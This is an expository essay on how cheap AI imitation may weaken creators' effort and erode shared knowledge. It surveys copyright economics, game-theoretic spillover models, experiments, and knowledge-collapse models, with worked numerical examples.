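# Free-riding on creative work when AI makes imitation cheap: creators' effort and the quality of shared data

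## The incentive problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, music or code after being trained on very large collections of existing work. Most of that work was made by people, such as illustrators, novelists, journalists, programmers and volunteers who answer strangers' questions online. Anyone can now use these systems to get something close to good human work for very little money. The people who make the originals may then get fewer sales, a smaller audience or less recognition, and may put less effort into their next piece. Economists treat this as a problem of incentives, and they studied versions of it long before AI. The problem affects more than creators' incomes, because people learn from, and firms train AI models on, the same pool of accessible works and answers, called *shared data*.

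Arguments about the problem often confuse four quantities that can change independently. *Output* is the number of works. *Effort* is the time, skill and money a creator puts into a work, which researchers seldom observe directly. *Quality* is how good the finished work is for the people who use it. *Welfare* is the value everybody gets from the work, minus the value of the resources used to make it. A photographer who uploads half as many pictures has reduced output but may be spending longer on each. A novelist who drafts with an AI tool may reduce effort without changing quality. Welfare can rise while the other three fall, if enough new people use the remaining works.

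### Why creative work invites free-riding

A story or an image file is *nonrival*, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Once it is online, it is also hard to stop people from using it. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible copyright reforms, reports that some web crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) ignore the standards for keeping them out, and that a site that blocks a crawler may drop out of search results if the search engine relies on that crawler.

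These two properties encourage *free-riding*, which means benefiting from work that others paid to produce without sharing its cost. Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, explain how this happens with books. The author and publisher pay once for writing and editing, however many copies they sell, while a copier pays only for the copies. If anyone may copy, competition pushes the price down to the cost of one more copy. That leaves nothing to cover the writing, and an author who foresees this does not write the book. The problem is worse because nobody knows beforehand which books will sell. Income from the successes has to cover losses on the failures, but a copier can wait and copy only the successes.

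Landes and Posner also list things that protected authors even without copyright. The copy might be worse than the original, the copier had some costs, copying took time, and publication brought many authors prestige or a higher salary on top of royalties. Generative AI plausibly weakens several of these protections, since it works in seconds and produces new wording or a new picture rather than the blurred duplicate an older copier made. Authors may still gain prestige, but only where readers learn who did the work.

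Giving creators exclusive rights is the traditional remedy, but it limits the use of what they create. Arrow (1962) made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, where "invention" broadly means the production of knowledge. If passing on existing knowledge costs nothing, society does best when everyone can have it free, but then nobody has a reason to invest in producing it. A property right provides that reason by letting the owner charge, which excludes some people who could have been served at no cost. Arrow expected a market economy to invest too little in research and, where firms managed to own the results, to underuse them.

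He doubted that any law could close the gap. Suppose someone discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might in principle cover every manufacturer who relies on that property, but it would hardly cover an inventor who hears of the result and tests related metals, even though that inventor is also using the discovery.

Landes and Posner call the balance between access and incentives "the central problem in copyright law". They point out that authors borrow plots, characters and chord progressions from earlier authors. Stronger protection makes new work harder or more expensive to create, because later authors have to search for protected material, disguise what they borrow or pay for permission. Past some point, more protection could reduce the number of works created.

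For arguments about AI training, it helps to separate the stock of existing works from the flow of future ones, as Peukert (2025) does in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament. If nobody pays for works, the flow may shrink, but the stock will not. On his account, the economic purpose of copyright is to bring about future works, not to insure the income from old ones. Fairness may be a reason to pay for old works, but that is a different argument. The two are also not fully separate, since many creators live on royalties from old works while they make new ones.

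The dispute over AI training has turned the two ends of the old trade-off into rival legal regimes. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, call one a "free for all". Developers take what they find, usually claiming fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without consent. The other regime is strict property rights, under which developers must reach agreements with the owners. Dai and colleagues instead favour a *data intermediary*, which sells many creators' work together to AI firms and divides the proceeds.

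### Three ways AI can cut a creator's return

**AI output competes with the work.** For example, a magazine might generate an illustration that it would once have commissioned. Word-for-word copying is probably a small part of this competition. Peukert reports that extracting the first Harry Potter novel from a language model would take at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable skill, while a used copy sells for less than $2. The likelier threat is a new work that serves the same purpose. A model trained only on licensed pictures could produce such a work without drawing on anything by the illustrator who lost the commission, so a rule about consent to training would not necessarily restore that income. The same tools can also help creators by making them more productive, as the UK Government notes.

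**AI answers divert the audience.** For about two decades, according to an article in the economics publication ProMarket, websites supplied content and search engines sent them visitors, who brought advertising revenue and subscriptions. Google's AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the ordinary links, may break that exchange. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, report a field experiment with more than 1,000 users in which AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary links by about 39.8% and left users no more satisfied with their searches. Publishers say the summaries replace their pages, while platforms say the links inside the summaries send readers on to them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, test both claims on Wikipedia. For news, Peukert cites an early comparison in which total traffic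 to outlets held steady after AI Overviews arrived in the United States, relative to the EU, where Google had not yet launched them. This finding is compatible with the experiment's, since many readers reach news sites without searching. Losing audience may or may not lead creators to write less.

**AI tools can use one creator's work to help rivals.** *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes two people producing material for the same platform. One publishes something good, which a model trains on or retrieves from the web while answering a request. The other uses that model to write something better with less effort. Economists call this gain in one creator's quality from another's effort a *spillover*. In this case, the audience may still want human work, but the creator who did the most has lost part of the advantage over competitors who did less.

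### Why less effort does not by itself prove harm

In a simple model of this trade-off, a creator chooses an amount of effort *e* at a cost of *e*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Each unit earns a return *R*, in money or anything else the creator values. The net gain is *Re* − *e*²/2, which is largest at *e* = *R*, where the cost of one more unit equals its return. If imitation takes a share *s* of the return, the net gain becomes (1 − *s*)*Re* − *e*²/2 and the best choice falls to *e* = (1 − *s*)*R*. With *R* = 1 and *s* = 0.4, effort drops from 1 to 0.6.

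Welfare depends on *v*, the value that society as a whole gets from each unit of effort, a number the creator can ignore. Suppose *v* is 1.2 before imitation, a little above *R* because readers usually get more out of a work than they pay for it. Welfare is *ve* − *e*²/2, or 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Imitation raises *v* by letting more people benefit from each unit of effort, and its effect on welfare depends on how much *v* rises.

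| Case | Value per unit (*v*) | Effort | Creator's net gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After, access widens slightly | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| After, break-even | about 1.47 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| After, access widens a lot | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.32 |

Whichever way access changes, the creator loses nearly two thirds of the net gain and effort falls by 40%. Yet society is worse off in one case and much better off in another, so a finding of lower effort alone does not show that welfare fell. However, the break-even point rises steeply as imitation takes more. At *s* = 0.8, *v* would have to triple to 3.6.

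Higher welfare does not settle the policy question either. In the most favourable case, a scheme that somehow kept *v* at 2.5 and brought effort back to 1 would raise welfare from 1.32 to 2.0. A scheme that restored effort by shutting off the new access would return welfare to 0.7. This is Arrow's dilemma, and it is why a remedy's effect on welfare depends so much on how it pays creators.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) finds the same proportional fall in effort as the toy case. In its model, a creator chooses the quality *x* of a work at a cost of *x*²/2, and some consumers can get the same content through an AI product instead, with probability ρ. In the paper's main case, the creator charges ½(1 − ρ)*x*, half the potential customers buy, and revenue is ¼(1 − ρ)*x*. Without any licence payment from the AI firm, the creator's best choice of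 quality is therefore (1 − ρ)/4, so a leak of ρ reduces quality by the fraction ρ. Quality was too low even before AI, because the creator captured only part of the work's value. With no leak, the creator chooses a quality of 1/4, although the benefit to consumers alone would justify 1/2.

Both models hold the cost of creating fixed, which is their biggest omission. If AI tools halved the cost in the example, to *e*²/4, the creator would choose an effort of 1.2 despite the lost 40%. Something like this happened with file-sharing. In Peukert's review, estimates of lost sales in music, film and software range from 3.5% to 64%, while other studies found no loss or even a gain. Over the same period, digital technology made creating and distributing works so much cheaper that the number of new ones rose enormously. Artists also spend more time on their art when they expect it to pay better, according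 to research that Peukert cites, but self-expression and status matter to them as well.

### Equilibrium and difference-in-differences

A single creator facing a fixed return makes the best choice available. When each creator's return depends on what the others do, economists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Ohayon and colleagues write the condition as *U*ᵢ(**x**) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ′, **x**₋ᵢ). The left side is creator *i*'s payoff when everyone follows the list of choices **x**, and the right side is the payoff if *i* alone switches to another choice *x*ᵢ′.

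Two food writers are each deciding whether to test a recipe, which takes effort they value at 3. Both use an AI tool that learns from whatever either publishes, so each tested recipe is worth 2 to each of them. If both test, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, but either could stop testing and get 2 from the other's work. If neither tests, both get 0, and a writer who starts testing alone gets 2 − 3 = −1. An equilibrium is a prediction of where choices will settle, whether or not the outcome is good. Here, the equilibrium is that neither writer tests, even though both would prefer the outcome in which both test.

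To test such predictions, researchers must estimate what would have happened without AI. The most common method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. For example, Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright in 1801, under French rule, while six other Italian states did not until the mid-1820s. Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser traced 2,598 operas that premiered in the eight states between 1770 and 1900. According to *Copyright and Creativity* (2020), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their study, composers in the two copyright states went from 1.6 new operas per state a year to 4.6 by 1820. In the other states, output rose by half, from 1.4 to about 2.1. The increase was 3.0 in the copyright states and 0.7 in the others, so the estimated effect of the law is roughly 2.3 additional operas per state a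 year.

That subtraction depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The two groups had similar income, population and numbers of theatres, which makes this more plausible. There is also no sign that composers moved from the other Italian states to the ones with copyright, which would have raised one figure and lowered the other. But some productive composers did return from Austria and France, so part of the rise may be *selection*, a change in an average that comes from who takes part and not from anyone behaving differently. Operas per state measures output, and nobody can observe how hard any one composer worked. Giorcelli and Moser judged quality separately, by repeat performances and by which works survived on stage and in recordings, and found that it rose too.

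AI makes a comparison group harder to find. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have one because Google introduced AI Overviews in different places at different times. But chatbots and image generators reached most creative trades at almost the same time, so researchers often have to compare heavily exposed creators with lightly exposed ones, and the resulting estimate leaves out any effect common to both groups.

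### Positions and disputed questions

There are four competing positions. One is that AI reuse lowers creators' effort and, over time, depletes the knowledge everyone relies on. Another is that cheaper production and wider access outweigh the lost effort. Among those who want a remedy, some would let creators refuse reuse or charge for it, and others would pay creators through platforms or collectives. The evidence bears on five disputed questions: whether artists produce less, and if so whether copying is the reason; whether contributors to public knowledge withdraw; whether the quality of published work falls; whether shared data becomes worse for training AI; and whether the remedies already in use restore effort.

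## The case that AI reuse lowers creators' effort

Imitation can take a fixed share of a creator's return, but the loss can also grow with the creator's own effort if that effort makes competitors better. The spillover game of Ohayon and colleagues models this second case and provides the most direct formal argument that AI reuse lowers effort.

### How the game works

Several creators publish on one platform. Creator *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 is that creator's maximum. The cost of this effort, *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), starts at zero and rises at a constant or increasing rate. The finished work has a quality *Q*ᵢ, also between 0 and 1, which depends on everyone's effort because of spillovers. Extra effort by one creator never lowers the quality of another's work.

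The platform then divides users' attention, which has a fixed total of 1, among the creators. A creator's payoff is their share of attention minus the cost of their effort. The platform can measure quality, for instance through users' engagement, but it cannot observe effort, so it can reward an article for being good but not for the time spent reporting it.

Ohayon and colleagues give a formula for quality in a network of creators:

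*Q*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ + Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality that creator *i* gets from a unit of effort when working alone, *q*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from creator *j*, and the sum runs over all the other creators. Suppose *q*ᵢ is 0.4 and one colleague, working at full effort, provides help of strength 0.4. An effort of 0.5 then yields a quality of 0.4, instead of the 0.2 it would yield without help. But the creator's own effort multiplies everything in the brackets, so a creator who makes no effort gets a quality of zero, however much good work there is to borrow.

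This formula satisfies the paper's central assumption, ∂²*Q*ᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ ≥ 0, which means that other people's effort never reduces, and may increase, the extra quality a creator gets from working a little harder. Under this assumption, spillovers alone give nobody a reason to work less.

Older models of shared goods often assume the reverse. In *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007), people benefit from what their neighbours provide, and there is always an equilibrium in which some contribute while others free-ride. A new link between two people improves access but weakens the incentive to contribute, even though nobody competes for attention. Some uses of AI plausibly fit these older models better. For example, a programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot has little reason to write another one.

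Whether AI replaces effort or makes it more productive may depend on how people use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed about half of 211 undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. In their model, a student who uses AI as a tutor gets more out of studying, while a student who has AI write the essay no longer improves it by working, and so works less. Access to AI raised scores on a test taken without it by 7.2 percentage points, from 56.3% in the control group, and by 3.9 points a week later. Of the students who used AI, 61% mostly worked with it and 9% mostly had it do the work. Those who mostly had it do the work submitted better essays than the control group, but did no better than that group when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so differences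 between them may explain some of these results, and none of them was competing for an audience. Still, the results suggest that the assumption that AI replaces effort is reasonable for some uses and wrong for others.

### What competition for attention adds

A two-creator example shows why reuse discourages creators. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ohayon and colleagues. A *source* works alone and, with effort *x*₁, produces work of quality *Q*₁ = *x*₁/2. A *reuser* benefits from the source's work and, with effort *x*₂, produces work of quality *Q*₂ = *x*₂(1 + *x*₁)/2. Effort *x* lowers each creator's payoff by *x*²/2.

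Suppose first that there is no contest and each creator receives a payment equal to the quality of their own work. The source chooses an effort of 0.50 whether or not anyone reuses the result. Reuse raises the reuser's effort from 0.50 to 0.75 because of the spillover.

Now let the two share a fixed amount of attention in proportion to quality, so that the source gets *Q*₁/(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂). If there is no spillover and *Q*₂ is just *x*₂/2, both choose 0.50. With the spillover, the source's share is *x*₁/*D*, where *D* = *x*₁ + *x*₂(1 + *x*₁). Each creator works until a little more effort costs as much as the attention it brings in:

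- for the source, *x*₂/*D*² = *x*₁
- for the reuser, *x*₁(1 + *x*₁)/*D*² = *x*₂

In the solution, the source's effort is about 0.41 and the reuser's is about 0.48, both down from 0.50. At the old effort of 0.50, extra effort used to bring the source attention at a rate of 0.50 per unit. With reuse, that rate falls to 0.32 because the source's own effort makes the rival more productive. If the rival were 50% more productive for an unrelated reason, the rate would fall only to 0.48. The reuser works slightly less because a creator who is already ahead has less attention left to win.

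| Cost of effort | Spillover | Source's effort | Reuser's effort | Total quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*²/2 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| *x*²/2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| *x*/2 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| *x*/2 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Total quality rises in the first pair of rows, even though both creators work less, because the reuser gets more out of each unit of effort. In the second pair, where every unit of effort costs the same, total quality falls. With the curved cost, the source gives up its highest-cost units of effort first, so each further cut saves less and soon isn't worth making. With a constant cost, the saving doesn't shrink, so the source's cuts aren't limited in this way. The argument therefore predicts lower effort in both cases, but not whether quality rises or falls.

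Ohayon and colleagues define welfare as total quality, without subtracting the creators' costs. By that measure, reuse raises welfare in one case and lowers it in the other. If costs are subtracted and a unit of quality is worth 1 to society, welfare rises in both cases, because the two creators had been spending part of their effort on taking attention from each other, which benefits no one else. In the constant-cost case, welfare falls only if a unit of quality is worth more than about 4.8.

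The source's loss also depends on how much one person's effort helps a given rival. A second quality formula in the paper, less favourable to the argument, is based on scaling laws, the measured relation between the amount of data and a model's performance. In this formula, a model's shortfall from perfect performance shrinks as the pool of content grows, with an exponent of about 0.095, so doubling the entire pool removes only about 6% of the shortfall. A single illustrator among millions would then add almost nothing to competitors' tools through training, and could not weaken those competitors by reducing their own effort. The argument is much stronger where a tool looks up one particular article and a rival publishes a rewritten version.

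### Why effort may never settle

The example above has an equilibrium. Ohayon and colleagues prove that some cases have none, under two common rules for dividing attention.

One rule gives all the attention to whoever has the best work. In the paper's counterexample, the first creator gets a quality of *x*₁/2 from effort *x*₁, the second gets *x*₂ from effort *x*₂, and each creator's effort reduces their utility by a quarter of that effort. The loser gets no attention and so stops working. The winner can then cut effort almost to nothing and still win, but this lets the loser overtake with little effort, and the cycle repeats. A tie does not last either, because the second creator can take all the attention by working slightly harder. This counterexample contains no spillover, so it shows a weakness of all-or-nothing contests in general and is not evidence about AI.

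The counterexample for proportional sharing does depend on reuse. The source's work has quality *x*₁/2 and the reuser's has quality *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their efforts. Each creator's payoff is again their share of attention minus a quarter of their effort. When both are active, the source's share is 1/(1 + 2*x*₂), which doesn't depend on the source's own effort because working harder improves both creators' work in the same proportion. The source therefore cuts its effort to zero. With nothing to build on, the reuser stops too. But once neither is producing, the source can capture all the attention with a tiny effort, and the reuser then returns with an effort of about 0.91.

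This reuser has no ability of their own, which is an extreme assumption. In the two-creator example, the reuser could produce something alone, and effort did settle. So the proof shows that these rules can fail, not that they usually do. It also covers only fixed choices of effort, and contests like these can have equilibria in which people randomise. Where no equilibrium exists, the model predicts no stable level of effort, low or otherwise. This is one reason Ohayon and colleagues propose a payment rule under which a creator's reward does not depend on rivals' quality.

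### An earlier model with AI as a competitor

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) took an early step towards this theory in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. In their model, an AI system competes directly with people and produces more as they produce more, because it trains on their work. Each side attracts attention in proportion to its "volume", a single number that combines how much a creator makes with how good it is, so when volume falls, the results don't show whether output or quality fell.

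Yao and colleagues prove that when another human creator joins, the combined volume of the existing creators falls, but they do not prove that each creator's volume falls. It does in the simplest case, with identical creators, fixed attention, no AI and a cost of *x*²/2. Adding a third creator then lowers each existing creator's volume from 0.50 to about 0.47, while the total rises from 1.0 to about 1.4.

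A more capable AI competitor also reduced the total volume of human work in their simulations. They prove that this reduction has a limit in large markets, and take this as a sign that human and AI creators can coexist. The limit is not very reassuring, because it allows larger reductions as AI gets better at turning human work into its own, and it applies only to the total, so any particular creator could still lose more.

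Later in the paper, every creator can use the AI at no cost, and those with the highest costs tend to switch to it. The total volume of human work falls as AI improves, but the average volume per person still working by hand rises, partly because the least productive people have left and partly because those who remain face less competition. Someone who studied only the remaining creators could easily conclude that AI had made people more productive. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a bleaker outcome, in which no creator strictly prefers working by hand in equilibrium once AI is open to everyone, although some may be indifferent.

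Yao and colleagues also construct a case with several topics in which two creators keep switching between using AI and working by hand. When the first adopts AI, the second faces tougher competition and works less. This leaves the AI with poorer material, so the first creator goes back to working by hand and the second tries AI. Their one-topic version has a stable outcome, under some conditions on how fast AI output and attention grow.

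### If attention grows

Ohayon and colleagues assume a fixed stock of attention, which is a strong assumption, and they list removing it as future work. Better content may bring more people to a platform. If attention grew in exact proportion to total quality, each creator's attention would equal the quality of their own work, and creators would no longer compete for it. This is the no-contest case above, in which reuse raised effort.

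Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study an intermediate case. In their main simulations, with 20 creators, doubling the total quality of human work increases traffic by about 74%. A more capable AI still lowered the quality of what people made, and the gap closed only as the platform passed nearly all its AI revenue on to creators. With the same growth rate in the two-creator example, the source's effort falls by about 8%, from 0.51 to 0.47, which is less than half the 18% drop when attention is fixed. The reuser's effort rises to 0.68 instead of falling.

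Keinan and Ben-Porat assume that only human work draws people to the platform. If AI-made content drew its own audience, some of those people might go on to look at human work, and the damage would be smaller still. But attention for human work can also shrink. Agarwal and Sen measured a large drop in clicks when search pages carried AI summaries, and neither model includes this loss.

### If creators care about more than attention

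Many creators would do some of their work for its own sake. Suppose both creators in the fixed-attention example, with the curved cost, also get satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of effort, as much as attention was worth to them at the start. Without reuse, they choose an effort of about 0.81. With reuse, the source's effort drops to about 0.69, a fall of 14% instead of the 18% without this satisfaction. So other motives raise effort a lot, but in this example they do little to protect it from reuse.

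Using AI may weaken those motives as well. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 651 participants to compare how creators felt about work made with and without AI. Creators reported less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake), less positive feeling and a weaker sense of authenticity for AI-assisted work, along with more guilt, shame and disgust. But a person can feel less attached to a piece of work and still spend as long on it. The findings also concern people who use AI themselves, so in the game they are evidence about the reuser's motives. They do not show that an artist who avoids AI enjoys drawing less because others imitate the drawings.

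### If effort moves to work that is harder to copy

Creators in the game choose only how hard to work, whereas real creators also choose what to make. When Yao and colleagues simulated five topics of different popularity, creators concentrated on the popular ones while AI was weak. Once AI was strong enough, they moved to niche topics, where it had less human work to learn from. Total effort may then change little, even though effort on the popular topics collapses.

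Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards can steer effort in this way. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. They told some writers that a limited number of bonuses would go to the most original entries, and others that everyone who met a standard of technical quality would get one. Among writers with AI, the contest for originality led to less word-for-word use of AI text, more varied writing and modestly lower technical quality. The increase in variety was statistically clear only for the pitches, and in both tasks the writing remained less varied than that of people working without AI. Competition that rewards being different therefore need not produce free-riding. But participants could not reuse each other's entries, and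 an original story may still be easy to copy once it is online.

Evidence from businesses is harder to interpret. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared the web pages of 30 news publishers with those of 100 large retailers before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Interactive elements on the news pages rose by 68.1% relative to the retail pages, and elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31.2%, although the second result is only weakly significant. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards content that language models cannot easily reproduce. But the interactive elements include buttons and input fields, and advertising components also grew by about half, so a publisher could show the same pattern even if its reporters worked exactly as before. Images and video, which are more obvious signs of richer journalism,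 did not grow clearly faster than on the retail sites. Advertisements for editorial jobs did not fall relative to those for other jobs, which counts against the idea that publishers generally cut back on producing news. However, job advertisements measure demand for staff, not how much effort goes into each story.

Dai and colleagues argue that moving to original work may not pay if creators depend on selling to AI firms and one firm dominates the buying. In such a market, called a *monopsony*, the buyer can push the price down by buying less than would be best for society. In their model, original creators are people whose work keeps adding new information at the same rate however much they have already done, so ideally they would put in the most effort. Compared with that ideal, the dominant buyer's low price reduces their incentive by more than it reduces the incentive of ordinary creators.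 Experts and premium publishers usually have other ways to earn a living and may stop supplying AI firms altogether, though they can still write for subscribers or clients. Moving to original work therefore protects creators who have their own audience better than those who would have to live on what an AI firm pays.

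## The case that shared knowledge shrinks over time

Shared knowledge needs upkeep. Medical advice goes out of date when a new disease spreads, and instructions for a program stop working when the program changes. Even a small fall in effort can do more and more harm over time, because people who inherit less knowledge may also have less reason to add to it. A one-round model of a contest for attention leaves out this feedback, and several economists have built models that include it.

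### Learning as a by-product

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and usually also picks up something that would help other doctors. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that this by-product can dwindle when AI gives good advice about each case. In the long run, society can reach *knowledge collapse*, a state in which people stop producing the general knowledge that everyone relies on.

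In the model, each generation faces a task with two unknowns. The general unknown, such as how a disease works, is the same for everybody and drifts over time. The specific unknown, such as what is wrong with one patient, is something each person has to work out afresh. Someone who understands the patient but not the disease gains nothing.

Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case, where higher precision means smaller errors. A function *G* converts precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful. In the simplest version, where general knowledge is also worthless alone, a person's expected payoff is

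*G*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − *e*ᵅ/α

Here *e* is effort, and α sets how steeply its cost rises. Effort and AI advice both improve knowledge of the specific case:

*Y* = *s* + *e* + *τ*

The term *s* is what the person knows already, and *τ* is the accuracy of the advice. Effort also adds a little to the general knowledge of the next generation, *X*′:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *ke*) + *d*

The number *k* is larger when more people pool what they learn, and *d* measures how fast the world changes. No one person's contribution noticeably changes *X*′, so people choose their effort based only on its effect on *Y*. AI advice substitutes for some of that effort but adds nothing to the pool.

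The table shows where this process settles for different levels of AI accuracy when α = 2, *s* = 1, *k* = 10 and *d* = 0.25. These parameters are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu and colleagues.

| AI accuracy (*τ*) | Effort | Chance of getting the general part right | Chance of getting the specific part right | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 0.65 |
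| 2 | 0.034 | 69% | 92% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 53% | 97% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 20% | 99.9% | 0.20 |

Long-run welfare peaks when AI advice is only modestly accurate. Once the advice is right 92% of the time, making it better helps only a little, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak if people start out knowing enough about their own cases. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

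The harm takes time to appear. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 4 in this example, the first generation still has all the old general knowledge, and its welfare rises from 0.58 to 0.81. The first six generations are better off than they would have been without AI, and the seventh is the first to be worse off. Workplace studies that find higher productivity soon after AI arrives are therefore compatible with the model. But the model's measure of welfare counts only the long run, so it leaves out those six generations' gains. A reader who cares about those generations might accept higher accuracy than the level that maximises long-run welfare.

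### How sharply people respond

General knowledge shrinks gradually in the table, but it can also collapse abruptly. Whether it can do so depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its return changes by 1%. In this model the elasticity is 1/(α − 1), which is 1 in the table. Acemoglu and colleagues show that abrupt collapse becomes possible when the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the return to effort reduces effort by about a third.

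When general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the return to effort is proportional to the square root of *X*. If *X* halves, the necessary effort falls to a quarter of its former level. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. The cutoff is an elasticity of 4, at which actual effort also falls to a quarter.

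Above this cutoff, society has two stable steady states, or levels of general knowledge that maintain themselves: a high one and zero. A tipping point lies between them. More accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, only the zero state remains, and general knowledge disappears no matter how much there was at the start.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who withholds AI advice until knowledge has recovered, then caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. When the community that pools knowledge is very large, that level is 1/α of the collapse threshold, the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the cap is more than 80% of the threshold, and a regulator who misjudged the parameters could easily exceed it. In *The tragedy of the cognitive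 commons*, a published critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add the political objection that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse and that an international cap would be hard to agree on or enforce.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which sudden collapse depends. It probably differs between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning to hold a licence and avoid being sued, whereas someone fixing a spreadsheet may stop learning as soon as the AI supplies an answer. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, likewise describes mandatory training as slowing the decline.

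However, a low elasticity protects only against sudden collapse. The elasticity in the table is well below 4, but highly accurate advice still leaves almost no effort because it makes the return to effort tiny. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how effort changes as teams receive AI assistants at different times. This would be useful evidence, but it would not show directly whether an occupation's elasticity is above or below the cutoff of 4, because their measure combines how far AI lowers the return to effort with how strongly people react to a lower return.

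### What could keep knowledge above zero

A fall to exactly zero also requires specific knowledge to be worthless on its own. If it had even a little value alone, people would still learn something when *X* was zero, and their effort would start to rebuild general knowledge as a by-product. The stock could still get stuck at a low level, but it would not vanish.

Everyone in the model is alike, and nobody works to improve public knowledge for its own sake. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out senior specialists whose main purpose is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. AI advice does not remove their motive, because solving their own cases is not why they learn. Even a few such people would eliminate the steady state in which public knowledge is zero.

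Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same result in an extension with *synthetic data*, material that AI systems generate themselves, such as proofs that software can check. In this version, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every generation, so the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. More accurate advice still reduces the stock of knowledge because it discourages people from learning.

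Long-run welfare is 0.20 in the last row of the table, but it would return to its original 0.58 if specialists or AI systems steadily supplied about 8% of what ordinary learning contributed before AI. General knowledge would still be much poorer than it was. The prediction that very accurate AI makes people worse off therefore depends heavily on the basic model's assumption that this contribution is zero. However, the supply of Robbins's specialists may not stay constant, because they learned as beginners by working through cases, and a generation that leaves those cases to AI may produce fewer specialists.

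Kallel and El Louadi think the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds no general knowledge. AI systems already make discoveries that anyone can build on, such as the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort adds more to general knowledge. And people may use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the solutions. If these contributions grow quickly enough as AI improves, general knowledge can grow with them.

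Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which more accurate AI also helps people pool what they know. With the cost of effort used in the table, general knowledge would still approach zero as accuracy rose without limit, unless the effective size of the community eventually grew by about 65% with each one-unit rise in accuracy. Direct discovery by AI seems most likely to keep pace in fields like mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and least likely where learning something new means following patients for years.

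How AI pools knowledge may also matter. In a follow-up paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that an AI system that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of settings. They also find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. These findings qualify the first model's conclusion that better pooling always helps.

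People in the original model choose their effort before they see the AI's advice, so they cannot go back and learn after a bad answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves after copying fails. The simulations concern Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying can spread through a population without leaving it better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. With this relearning, copying does leave the population better off, but only if people notice the failure and still know how to learn without help.

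In a less optimistic reply, *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the mechanism and thinks markets make it worse, because finance, media and advertising pay well for predictions about individuals and poorly for checking and publishing knowledge. He does not estimate the size of this effect.

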